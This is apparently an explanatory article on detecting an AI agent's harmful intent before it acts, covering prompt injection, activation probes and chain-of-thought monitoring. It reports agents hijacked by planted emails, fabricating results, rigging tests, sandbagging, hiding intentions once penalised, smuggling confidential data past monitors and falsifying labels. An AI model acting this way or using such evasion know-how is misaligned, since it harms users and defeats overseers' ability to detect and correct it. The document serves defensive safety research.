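# Assessing an AI agent's internal state before it acts

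## What does it mean to assess an agent's state before it acts?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can take actions as well as write text. It reads a request, reasons in text, calls a tool such as a web search or an email account, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has an answer. People now give agents access to inboxes, code and payment systems, and an agent with that access can do harm. An outsider can turn it against its user by planting an instruction in the material it reads. It can also go wrong without an attacker, for instance by reporting work it never did.

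Pre-action assessment means estimating an agent's state or intent before it proposes an action, using either the text it has produced or the numbers inside the model. Another kind of safeguard works later, checking whether a rule permits the action the agent has proposed.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. The model produces new tokens one after another, and software converts them back into text. That text is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.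 The model can act on the email account only by writing a request, and the harness controls whether that request runs.

A language model turns input tokens into output tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the model's activations or hidden states. *The cognitive companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers and 2,560 numbers per token at each layer, so a 500-token email yields about 54 million numbers. These numbers hold what the model has extracted from the text so far, but people can't interpret them by looking at them. Researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations.

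Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer or the tool call. It is ordinary, readable text, but not everyone has access to it. In Bolin's example, the Codex program receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her inbox. The agent requests the mail tool, and the harness returns ten messages. One, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward a folder of private files to an outside address before doing anything else. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the agent reads and meant to make it serve someone other than its user. ITPro describes nearly the same case in its account of OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in OpenAI's browser. CyberScoop describes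 a variant from OpenAI's own demonstration, in which a planted email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's boss. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, treated it as authoritative and resigned on the user's behalf.

### Five places to look

The inbox agent goes through the loop at least twice, once to fetch the mail and once with the mail in its prompt. An observer could look at five moments during that second pass.

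| Moment | What an observer can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The model has read the email | The prompt contains an order that the user did not write, and the activations may register it | Whether the agent will treat it as an order |
| Just before the first reasoning token | The internal state from which the reasoning will start | Where the reasoning will lead |
| During the reasoning | What the model writes about the email, and how its activations shift | Whether the written reasons are the ones that drive the action |
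| The agent proposes a tool call | The tool, the recipient and the files | Why the agent asked for it |
| The call has run | What happened | How to undo it, if anyone can |

Pre-action assessment takes place in the first three moments. The reading and the instant before the first reasoning token are part of a single computation, because the model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. They differ in position, so an observer can take activations either at the email's tokens or at the end of the prompt, where a marker opens the assistant's turn.

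The choice of position matters, and a later position is not necessarily better. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared positions in two models and found that traces of an injected instruction were strongest near that marker. The traces could persist after the reasoning, but they weakened once the model had written its tool call.

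The best moment to predict the agent's own decisions is less clear. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict before the first reasoning token whether a model would call a tool. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a reasoning model whose activations at that moment provided little more information than the input text did. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports that needless tool calls were far easier to predict at the end of the reasoning.

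A text filter can also work when the agent reads its input, without access to the model. In its guidance on agent security, Google treats the handoff of incoming data to the agent's reasoning core as a critical point, since the system has to tell the user's commands from untrusted content there. This is hard in the inbox case because the request for a summary and the order to forward files reach the model in the same stream of tokens.

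Assessing the agent's state after the call has run gives the most certain knowledge but is the least useful. Once the agent has sent the private files, a correct diagnosis can help only later users. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes sending communications as irreversible, along with financial transactions and the deletion of data, and recommends layers of checks before actions, during execution and across steps. The harness's last chance to block the call is when the agent proposes it, and a rule against sending files to unknown addresses would work at that point whatever the agent's reasons were.

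### Four things an assessor might estimate

"Is something wrong with this agent?" is too vague a question to build a detector for. Each experiment has a narrower target, and these targets differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

Exposure means that a hostile instruction has reached the agent. Dong and colleagues mark a turn as exposed when the latest tool result contains an injected attack, whether or not the agent obeys it. The inbox agent is exposed as soon as the ten messages come back, even if it then ignores the stranger's instruction and writes a good summary.

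Esakkiraja and colleagues use a probe to detect a model's decision to act, specifically whether it will call a tool. The prediction can be checked against the transcript, but it doesn't show whether the action is acceptable. The inbox agent calls one tool to read the mail and would call another to forward the files, and a detector of upcoming tool calls should respond to both.

Another state to assess is intent to deceive. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents broken tools and missing files, without telling them to deceive, and recorded whether they admitted the failure or covered it up with guesses and fabrications. In the inbox example, this could happen without a stranger's involvement if the mail server returned an error and the agent summarised messages it never opened. Li and colleagues define a "behaviorally decisive step" as the first step at which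 the agent's behaviour reveals whether it will be honest, and their detector sees only what came before it. The labels still come from what the agent eventually did, so the detector predicts deceptive conduct, and calling this "intent" is an interpretation that the labels cannot confirm.

Degradation is the least sinister of the four, since a degraded agent may be entirely honest. Khan and Khan sort agents into those that are on track, looping, drifting from the task or stuck. An inbox agent is degraded in this sense if it keeps rereading the same three newsletters, or if it turns to the subject of one and never returns to the summary. Khan and Khan's work is a small feasibility study whose probe learned from 35 examples with approximate labels, so it is more useful as a definition of degradation than as proof that anyone can detect it.

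Evidence for one of these does not transfer to another. For example, an agent can be exposed to an injected instruction without obeying it. Dong and colleagues found that, in runs where the injected instruction reached the agent, the attack succeeded 24.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 0.4% of the time against the much larger GLM-5.2. A detector that perfectly identified exposure on GLM-5.2 would raise about 250 alarms for each successful attack, so its alarms would be nearly useless for predicting harm.

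The agent's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what it will do either. Dong and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B was exposed and the probe had caught it. In 30.9% of them, the agent never considered the risk in its reasoning. In 47.0%, it recognised the risk but still failed to defend itself. It both rejected the instruction in writing and acted safely on that turn in only the remaining 22.1%. So "this email looks suspicious" in the chain of thought is some evidence of what the agent noticed, but rather weak evidence of how it will act.

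The inference fails in other cases too. An exposure detector finds nothing when the mail server breaks and the agent invents a summary. A hijacked agent may not deceive anyone, since it could forward the files and say so in its summary, as though the user had asked for it. A loop may have an innocent cause or result from an attack. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes attacks that reword retrieved text so that the agent doubts itself and keeps checking, which raised its token costs by up to 194%. From the outside, this could look much like an agent struggling with a hard task.

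### Adversarial, compromised and "cognitive"

In adversarial reasoning, the agent itself works against its user or operator, for example by planning to deceive them. An agent that knowingly passes off an invented summary as real is adversarial. Reasoning is compromised when outside input has redirected it, as when the agent forwards the files on a stranger's orders.

OWASP (2025), whose lists of software risks many security teams use, ranks compromise first among its ten risks for agents, calling it "Agent Goal Hijack". Its real-world example is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. Attackers can also compromise an agent long before it meets its user. *A Survey on Agentic Security* cites an experiment in which as few as 30 poisoned samples planted a backdoor in an agent. The backdoor changed intermediate steps, such as which outside services the agent called, but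 left the final answers correct, so checking only the answers would have missed it.

Security lists do not always distinguish an agent following a foreign instruction from one following its own plan. The "Rogue Agents" entry, as reproduced in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, covers "compromised or malicious agents" together. This is reasonable for a team that has to contain the damage, since the containment may well be the same. An assessor has more reason to separate them, because a foreign instruction leaves text in the prompt that the assessor can look for, while the agent's own plan may not.

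"Cognitive state" is a functional term for the information in a model that bears on what it will do next. It does not imply consciousness or feeling. Authors disagree about where to look for it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses "cognitive properties" only for properties that cannot be determined from outside behaviour and require access to an agent's knowledge and reasoning.

Some security frameworks use the word in almost the opposite sense. In *Introducing Cognitive Degradation Resilience (CDR)*, a framework published by the Cloud Security Alliance, Huang, Atta and colleagues (2025) use "cognitive degradation" to mean a gradual decline in an agent's reasoning, memory and output. They measure it with an overlay "independent of model internals", whose "health probes" detect slow responses and timeouts rather than reading activations. *QSAF* (Atta, Baig and colleagues, 2025),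 the paper behind the framework, adds signals such as token load, planning loops and blank outputs. It describes degradation as an internal failure, unlike prompt injection, although an attacker introduces the instability in the first of its six stages.

Such telemetry may well catch a stuck agent, but it would probably miss the inbox attack, where the agent sends the files while responding promptly and staying within its token budget.

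### How researchers score a detector

Most detectors score each case, and someone picks a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Suppose a detector scores nine turns of an inbox agent, four with a hostile email and five without. The hostile turns score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches 75% of the hostile turns (three of four), which is its recall. It also flags 20% of the harmless turns (one of five), which is its false positive rate. With the threshold raised to 0.75, it no longer flags any harmless turns but misses a second hostile one, so the false positive rate falls to zero and recall to 50%.

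AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the four hostile turns with each of the five harmless ones gives 20 pairs. The hostile turns at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all five harmless ones, the turn at 0.6 outscores four, and the turn at 0.3 outscores three. The hostile turn therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, although an operator would find the two settings very different in practice.

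An AUROC also depends on which label the probe predicts. Dong and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-8B with the same data split and changed only the label. AUROC on unseen test sets ranged from 0.959 to 0.976 when the label was whether the latest tool result contained an attack, and from 0.825 to 0.891 when it was whether the attack eventually succeeded.

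## How much can an observer outside the model infer?

Li and colleagues had to infer their agents' intent from the agents' behavior, but an agent with harmful aims may behave exactly like one with harmless aims for a long time.

Suppose two copies of the inbox agent are both asked to summarise today's mail and check any figures in it against the user's private files. Agent A will do this, but Agent B will send the files to an outside address.

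| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists today's messages | Lists today's messages |
| 2 | Opens all ten | Opens all ten |
| 3 | Opens the folder of private files | Opens the folder of private files |
| 4 | Reads the budget file | Reads the budget file |
| 5 | Writes the user a summary | Emails the folder to an outside address |

Agent B needs the first four steps as much as Agent A does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the consequence exact:

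odds of B after the log = odds of B before the log × (probability of the log if B ÷ probability of the log if A)

After four steps the fraction in brackets is 1, so an observer who began by thinking that one agent in a thousand was like B should still think so. The fifth step makes the fraction enormous, but it is also the harmful action. Before then, the evidence fits both intentions, a problem called underdetermination. Behaviour can distinguish them only once they lead to different actions.

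Real logs rarely match this closely. A clumsy Agent B might open files the task didn't require, and a hijacked agent may obey the stranger's email at once. But an agent that plans to deceive has a reason to keep its early steps ordinary, so the log is likely to be least informative about the agents that worry people most.

An experimenter can sometimes distinguish between intentions that produce the same behavior by changing the situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. Wanting the coin and wanting to run right produce the same log until someone moves the coin. An operator watching a live agent usually can't run this kind of test.

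Test results can also be ambiguous because the agent may suspect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, encountered this problem with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took malicious actions in simulated cybersecurity exercises, such as trying to insert harmful code into an open-source project outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. These runs could come from an agent that attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, or from one that would also attack real targets. AISI was still running experiments to distinguish between these possibilities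 when OpenAI published the results.

### Who can see what

Besides reading the log, a model's developer can record activations at every layer, read the full chain of thought, and rerun a prompt with one thing changed. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can do the same. A company that pays to use a closed model sees its own prompts, the tool calls that pass through its harness, the final text and perhaps, as with Codex, a summary of the reasoning.

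An outside observer may not receive even a summary of the model's reasoning. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing, and AISI had intended to use such summaries for monitoring. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could see its chain of thought on two of them. It had no access to the chain of thought of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 when counting how often each model remarked on being tested. Ordinary customers have less access than these specialists, who had the developer's cooperation.

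Publishing a model's full reasoning would let outside observers infer more, but it might also make the reasoning less reliable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, warns that developers who show users the reasoning will come under legal and reputational pressure to train it to look safe. The paper makes no recommendation for or against publishing it.

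### Comparing a request with the agent's purpose

A customer who can't see inside the model can still write down what the agent is for and check each request against it. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Microsoft in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*. They give each agent an intent profile that lists its mission, the tasks it may perform, the tools and data it may use and on what conditions, and what it must refuse or pass to a human. A language model extracts the profile from the organisation's policies, the agent's role description and its configuration. Where these conflict, the organisation's policies come first and the configuration last.

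Before the agent acts, another model reads the profile, the request, the conversation so far and any tool results, and sorts the interaction into one of four classes. "Benign" requests fit the profile. "Out-of-scope" requests are innocent but not part of this agent's job. "Abusive" requests deliberately try to use the agent for something else, and "malicious" requests contain an attack. The same request can fall into different classes for different agents. For example, analyzing a prompt injection is ordinary work for a security analyst's agent but out of place for a travel planner.

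Copty and colleagues scored the classifier with macro-F1. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are right), and macro-F1 averages it over the four classes. On 887 synthetic cases covering 35 agents, a classifier that saw only the interaction reached 43%. Adding the raw policies and configuration raised this to 45%, and supplying the profile instead raised it to 79%. The profile comes from those same documents, so the gain seems to come from organising the material rather than from extra facts. Most of the improvement was in out-of-scope requests, which the classifier had mostly labelled benign without a profile. F1 for these requests rose from 8% to 76%.

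The labels look accurate, since a manual check of 100 cases found 98 correct. It is less certain how well the cases resemble real work, because GPT-5.4 wrote them to a fixed plan and used a short text summary in place of a real company's scattered policy documents.

The 79% measures the fit between a request and a purpose, and doesn't take the agent's state into account. Copty and colleagues themselves distinguish a malicious request, which is an attempt to cause "intent drift", from the drift itself, which happens if the agent's behaviour then departs from its profile. The classifier has no basis for judging an injected email differently for Qwen3-8B and GLM-5.2, although Dong and colleagues found Qwen3-8B far easier to hijack. It would also give Agents A and B the same verdict, because their user made the same legitimate request. The profiles did help to judge finished runs. On about 10,500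 simulated runs, a monitor with the profile reached an AUROC of 0.949, against 0.843 for one with no information about the agent. In the inbox case, however, the files would already have gone by the time the run finished.

### Reading the chain of thought

An observer can use the written reasoning to tell Agents A and B apart before the fifth step if B writes about its plan. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why B might do so.

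For hard tasks, a model has to do some of its reasoning in the text it writes. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, in which information moves up through the layers while the model computes a token. It can return from a late layer to an early one only through the token the model writes, which becomes input to the next pass. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore go through the text. This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, but models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

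The other reason is that models often reason aloud even when they don't need to, and this reasoning can be frank. Korbak and colleagues quote traces such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding only the final result, so the reasoning can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers.

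In an influential March 2025 study, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read another's reasoning during training to look for reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a trick, such as rigging a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Reading the reasoning caught more reward hacking than looking at actions alone. *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025) reports a wide gap in a different experiment. When nothing pushed the model to conceal its aims, monitors that read only the reasoning detected about 96–98% of malicious runs, while monitors that saw only the actions detected 8–20%.

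Those rates come from particular set-ups, and a developer also needs a measure that works across models. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of an agent's behaviour. The agent's reasoning need not be a complete or faithful record of its computation, as long as the monitor can predict the property correctly. Monitorability also depends on the monitor, so even honest reasoning in French is unmonitorable to one that doesn't know French.

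Their tests come in three kinds. Intervention tests measure whether the monitor can detect the influence of a change to the prompt. In one, the prompt included a statement that a model found to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge would not be deployed, and one model's reasoning then included the sentence "So choose C to be wrong." Process tests measure whether the monitor can tell which route the model took through a problem with few possible routes, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems will solve. Outcome-property tests use results that reveal the behaviour. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes all the task's tests, the model must have subverted them, and the monitoring test measures whether the reasoning contains evidence of that.

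Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate (the share of bad cases it catches) by its true negative rate (the share of harmless cases it leaves alone), and call the product g-mean². A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and clears 95% of harmless ones scores 0.76. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. They avoid F1 because it depends on how often a model misbehaves, so a change in the model's behavior could look like a change in monitorability.

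OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the suite's results across 24 test environments. In almost every setting, monitors did far better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could run a smaller model with more reasoning instead of a large model with little reasoning, and get similar ability that is easier to monitor, but this would take more computing power. One exception to the general result was a test of sycophancy, in which a model changes its behaviour to please the user, where scores were very low.

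The scores probably overstate slightly how well the method would work for judging an agent before it acts. The monitor that reads only the reasoning sees no tool calls and no final answer, which is close to the position of an observer before the act. In tests with tools, though, the agent keeps reasoning between calls, so some of the text the monitor reads may come after the act in question.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) publicly released most of the suite's datasets and the code for the metric in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a method that needs fewer resources: a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). Both methods require the reasoning itself, so an outsider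 can't use them on a closed model that returns only summaries.

### How training can teach concealment

Baker and colleagues also tried to use their monitor to improve the model. During training, they penalised the model whenever the monitor found bad intentions in its reasoning. The model learned to leave those intentions out of the text and continued to cheat. Training still rewarded successful cheating, so the model could keep that reward and avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it.

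Training can also change the reasoning indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights may produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can change the reasoning too. A penalty for length may teach a model to skip steps. Even a developer who only reads the reasoning to find and fix loopholes in the training tasks may end up selecting, over many training runs, for models that don't mention the loopholes.

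Developers have therefore tried to keep a model's chain of thought from the programs that grade it, but have not always succeeded. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some graders had received the reasoning of models in training, an error it found when it built a system to scan for such cases. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation that saw OpenAI's report in draft, examines the disclosure in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs, or trajectories.

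OpenAI concluded that the error probably did little damage. The graders' scores did not measurably change when they saw the reasoning, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on monitorability, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

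The remaining 20% is about rare remarks. Suppose that in 0.1% of the graded runs the model wrote that it wanted power, and the grader marked it down. That would be 15 in every million runs (1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%). The model might still learn to stop writing such things, while its monitorability score, which measures other behaviour, stayed flat. Redwood's reviewer put the chance that the training suppressed this kind of remark at around 3%. An outside observer would find it hard to bound the risk better, because it depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI used in total, which is a commercial secret. Even a tiny share of that total may exceed the amount of training in nearly all the research on how fast monitorability decays.

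Redwood Research distinguishes between using a model's reasoning to learn what sort of model it is and using it to catch a harmful action the model is planning. If a model had learned to keep quiet about its goals, its reasoning would not warn developers about what sort of model they had built, but it would probably still reveal a harmful action during planning. The second use matters more to someone watching Agent B, and the accident seems less serious for that use.

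Anthropic has done this too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company, like OpenAI, exposed chains of thought to the reward function, including about 8% of them in training its Mythos model. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

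In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to harm monitorability meaningfully, but cautioned that it had examined only two training runs. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that monitorability had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The system card attributes most of the decline to how little Astra writes. Its reasoning is shorter, more often empty or nearly so, and more likely to omit the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, much of the gap closed, but it remained in two tests. In one of them, on health questions, a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, so a reader would have no reason to suspect the opinion's influence.

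Astra's actions, by contrast, were easier to monitor than its predecessor's. This was partly real progress, since Astra more often acknowledged what had influenced its answers. But Astra also scored better in one test because it hid confidential figures badly. When both models smuggled the figures out in a document, GPT-5.6 Sol used subtle devices such as acrostics, while Astra usually left conspicuous blocks of encoded text.

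OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form or content of its own reasoning. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. When Astra was asked a trivia question and told to think about anything else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then answered correctly. High controllability means that a model could write innocent-looking reasoning if it had a reason to, but it doesn't mean that the model does so, or even that its reasoning is less informative in general. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship between them depended on the control task and the monitorability test.

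The change that matters most for the theory is that Astra can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI measured how hard a competition mathematics problem each model could solve at least half the time without written reasoning, with difficulty expressed as the time a person would need. The result was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, though AISI noted that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. Astra still has to write out its reasoning for hard tasks, but a task must now be harder to require this.

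OpenAI has not established why Astra's controllability rose. It is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place, and quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the rise. Controllability increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once and so allow more computation steps for each written token. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were still concerned about this architecture, though less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque.

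OpenAI said it released Astra despite the decline because its alignment tests showed the model respecting safety restrictions more often than its predecessor. Those tests mostly measure behaviour, so the problem of the matching logs applies to them too. Apollo found very little misconduct in Astra, but Astra remarked on being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting. Apollo therefore declined to treat the low rate of misconduct as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

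### Asking the agent

Asking the agent what it intends only gives an observer who cannot see its reasoning more behaviour to interpret. Agents A and B can both reply that they are preparing a summary.

OpenAI has tested questioning a model after it finishes a task. Its researchers kept the whole exchange in view and asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitoring improved, especially where the model had reasoned little the first time. Most of the improvement came from the new chain of thought the model wrote while preparing its reply. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the reply, and OpenAI concluded that models are not forthcoming with users. Customers of closed models typically get the reply but not the chain of thought.

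In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. But when Apollo followed up on the falsifications, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim to a human or withheld the correction.

Developers may be able to train for better answers. One method is the trained confession, a report on the model's own conduct that is separate from its answer to the user and is rewarded for honesty during training. OpenAI described its follow-up questions as similar in spirit and in December 2025 was still comparing the two methods. In the Astra system card, it lists confessions among the ways it might maintain monitorability. However, a grader can reward honesty only where it has an independent way to check the truth, and it usually has none for intentions that never led to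 an action. A confession also covers only what the model has already done, so in the inbox case it would give a warning only if the harness paused the agent and requested a confession before the email was sent.

An agent's admission that it has a bad plan is still useful evidence, because an innocent agent would seldom make one. A denial is much weaker evidence, and so far there is little reason to count it in the agent's favour.

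### How far to rely on written reasoning

One reason to rely on the chain of thought is that it can sometimes show whether an agent that did poorly on a safety test couldn't do better or chose not to. The agent's actions alone can't show this. The argument from the architecture also still has force, because OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task required inside unrelated text, although the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when the model can easily try again. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that the opportunity to monitor reasoning is fragile and recommends that developers make monitorability a key metric in development and deployment decisions.

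However, a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence than a damning one, and the formula for Agents A and B shows by how much. Suppose a monitor hardly ever flags a good agent. If it catches 96% of bad agents, the absence of a flag cuts the odds that an agent is bad by a factor of 25. If it catches half, the absence of a flag only halves those odds. The 96% comes from models under no pressure to conceal their aims, and an operator deploying a new model doesn't know which figure applies. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn of a false sense of safety when a task doesn't require written reasoning.

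Much of the disagreement is about whether the worst harms need long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. They leave the question open, because people are giving AI systems tasks in which a single careless or hostile step could do great damage. The inbox case needs only one such step, since Agent B could forward the folder with a single tool call and an empty chain of thought. A monitor could then rely only on the model's habit of thinking aloud, and Astra's shorter reasoning suggests that this habit is weakening.

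For an agent with access to private files, it therefore makes sense to raise an alarm when its reasoning shows signs of misbehaviour, but the absence of such signs is a poor basis for clearing it to act. If later models decline as Astra did, OpenAI expects that it would soon have much less confidence in its current monitors' ability to detect many forms of misbehaviour. It is investigating alternatives, including monitoring the model's activations.

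## How are a model's internal activations read?

Anyone with access to a model's activations can check them for warning signs, even when the chain of thought is short or empty. The simplest tool is a probe, which scores activations for one property chosen in advance. Newer methods turn activations into words. These descriptions can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but they can also be false.

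### Training a linear probe

Suppose a developer wants to detect planted instructions in the inbox agent's prompt. She collects transcripts and labels them 1 if they contain such an instruction and 0 if they don't. She then runs each transcript through the model and saves the activation vector, h, at one layer and one token position. She trains the probe only on these vectors and labels.

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the vector and a constant called the bias, b. It computes

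score = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the products. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability.

Suppose h has three numbers instead of thousands, with h = (1.2, −0.4, 0.8), w = (1.0, −0.5, 0.5) and b = −1.2. The products are 1.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which sum to 1.8. Adding the bias gives a score of 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.65 that the prompt contains a planted instruction.

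The developer finds w and b by minimising the logistic loss, a penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label. If p is the probe's probability, the loss is −ln(p) for an example labelled 1 and −ln(1 − p) for one labelled 0. The loss for the example above is 0.44 if the email was hostile and 1.04 if it was harmless. Confident mistakes produce a much larger loss. If the probe gives a harmless email a 0.99 probability of being hostile, the loss is 4.6. Software adjusts the weights and bias until the average loss stops falling. A probe with thousands of weights can easily fit chance patterns in a small training set, so developers usually also penalise large weights and test the probe on transcripts it hasn't seen.

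The resulting probability depends on the training mix. If half the training emails were hostile, a score of 0.65 assumes that half of all emails are hostile. The share in real inboxes is much lower, so an operator would normally use the score to rank emails and choose a threshold.

The first layers hold little beyond the identity of the current token, and the last ones mostly prepare the next token, so abstract properties tend to be easiest to read from the layers in between. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, an OpenAI study, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tried evenly spaced layers of a GPT-4o model and got the best results about three-quarters of the way up. That would be around layer 31 in the 42-layer Gemma model described earlier.

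Token position matters because a model's computation at each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. If a stranger's email turns hostile in its third sentence, a probe on the first sentence can't detect it. The end of the prompt is a natural place to probe, since the computation there can draw on everything the agent has read.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

A developer can also score every token and combine the scores, which is called pooling. Suppose 10 of a transcript's 1,000 tokens belong to the planted instruction and score 4 each, while the other 990 score −1 each. The mean is (40 − 990) ÷ 1,000 = −0.95, which looks harmless, but the maximum is 4.

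The maximum has the opposite weakness, because one stray token that scores 4 in a harmless transcript produces the same alarm, and a longer transcript has more chances to contain one. A compromise is to average over a short moving window and take the highest average. With a 10-token window, the highest average is still 4 if the 10 hostile tokens are adjacent, while a window with one stray 4 and nine scores of −1 averages only −0.5.

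Some researchers pool the activations across tokens before applying the probe. With a linear probe, averaging the activations first gives the same result as averaging the scores. Taking the maximum first changes the result a lot, because it picks the highest value of each number separately. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, become (1, 1), which the model never computed at any token. Tillman and Mossing found that pooling raw activations this way made their probes worse than using the last token.

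Probes take little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations to write its output. Scoring one of Gemma's 2,560-number vectors takes 2,560 multiplications, while the model performs billions for each token. An operator could run many probes on every token of every conversation, but using a second language model to read them all would take too much computation.

### Information that is readable but not used

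A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses that information, or uses it in the form the probe reads. The probe can be a useful detector either way. But if the label correlates with something else in the training transcripts, such as the word "password", the probe may fail on transcripts where that correlation doesn't hold.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, shows that a concept can be readable from a model's activations even when the model's output doesn't depend on the representation being read. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers could read the concept "Spanish" from its activations whatever task followed. They then replaced that representation with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the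 passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Only the question about the author depended on the copy of the concept that the researchers had changed. The pattern was much the same across eight passages.

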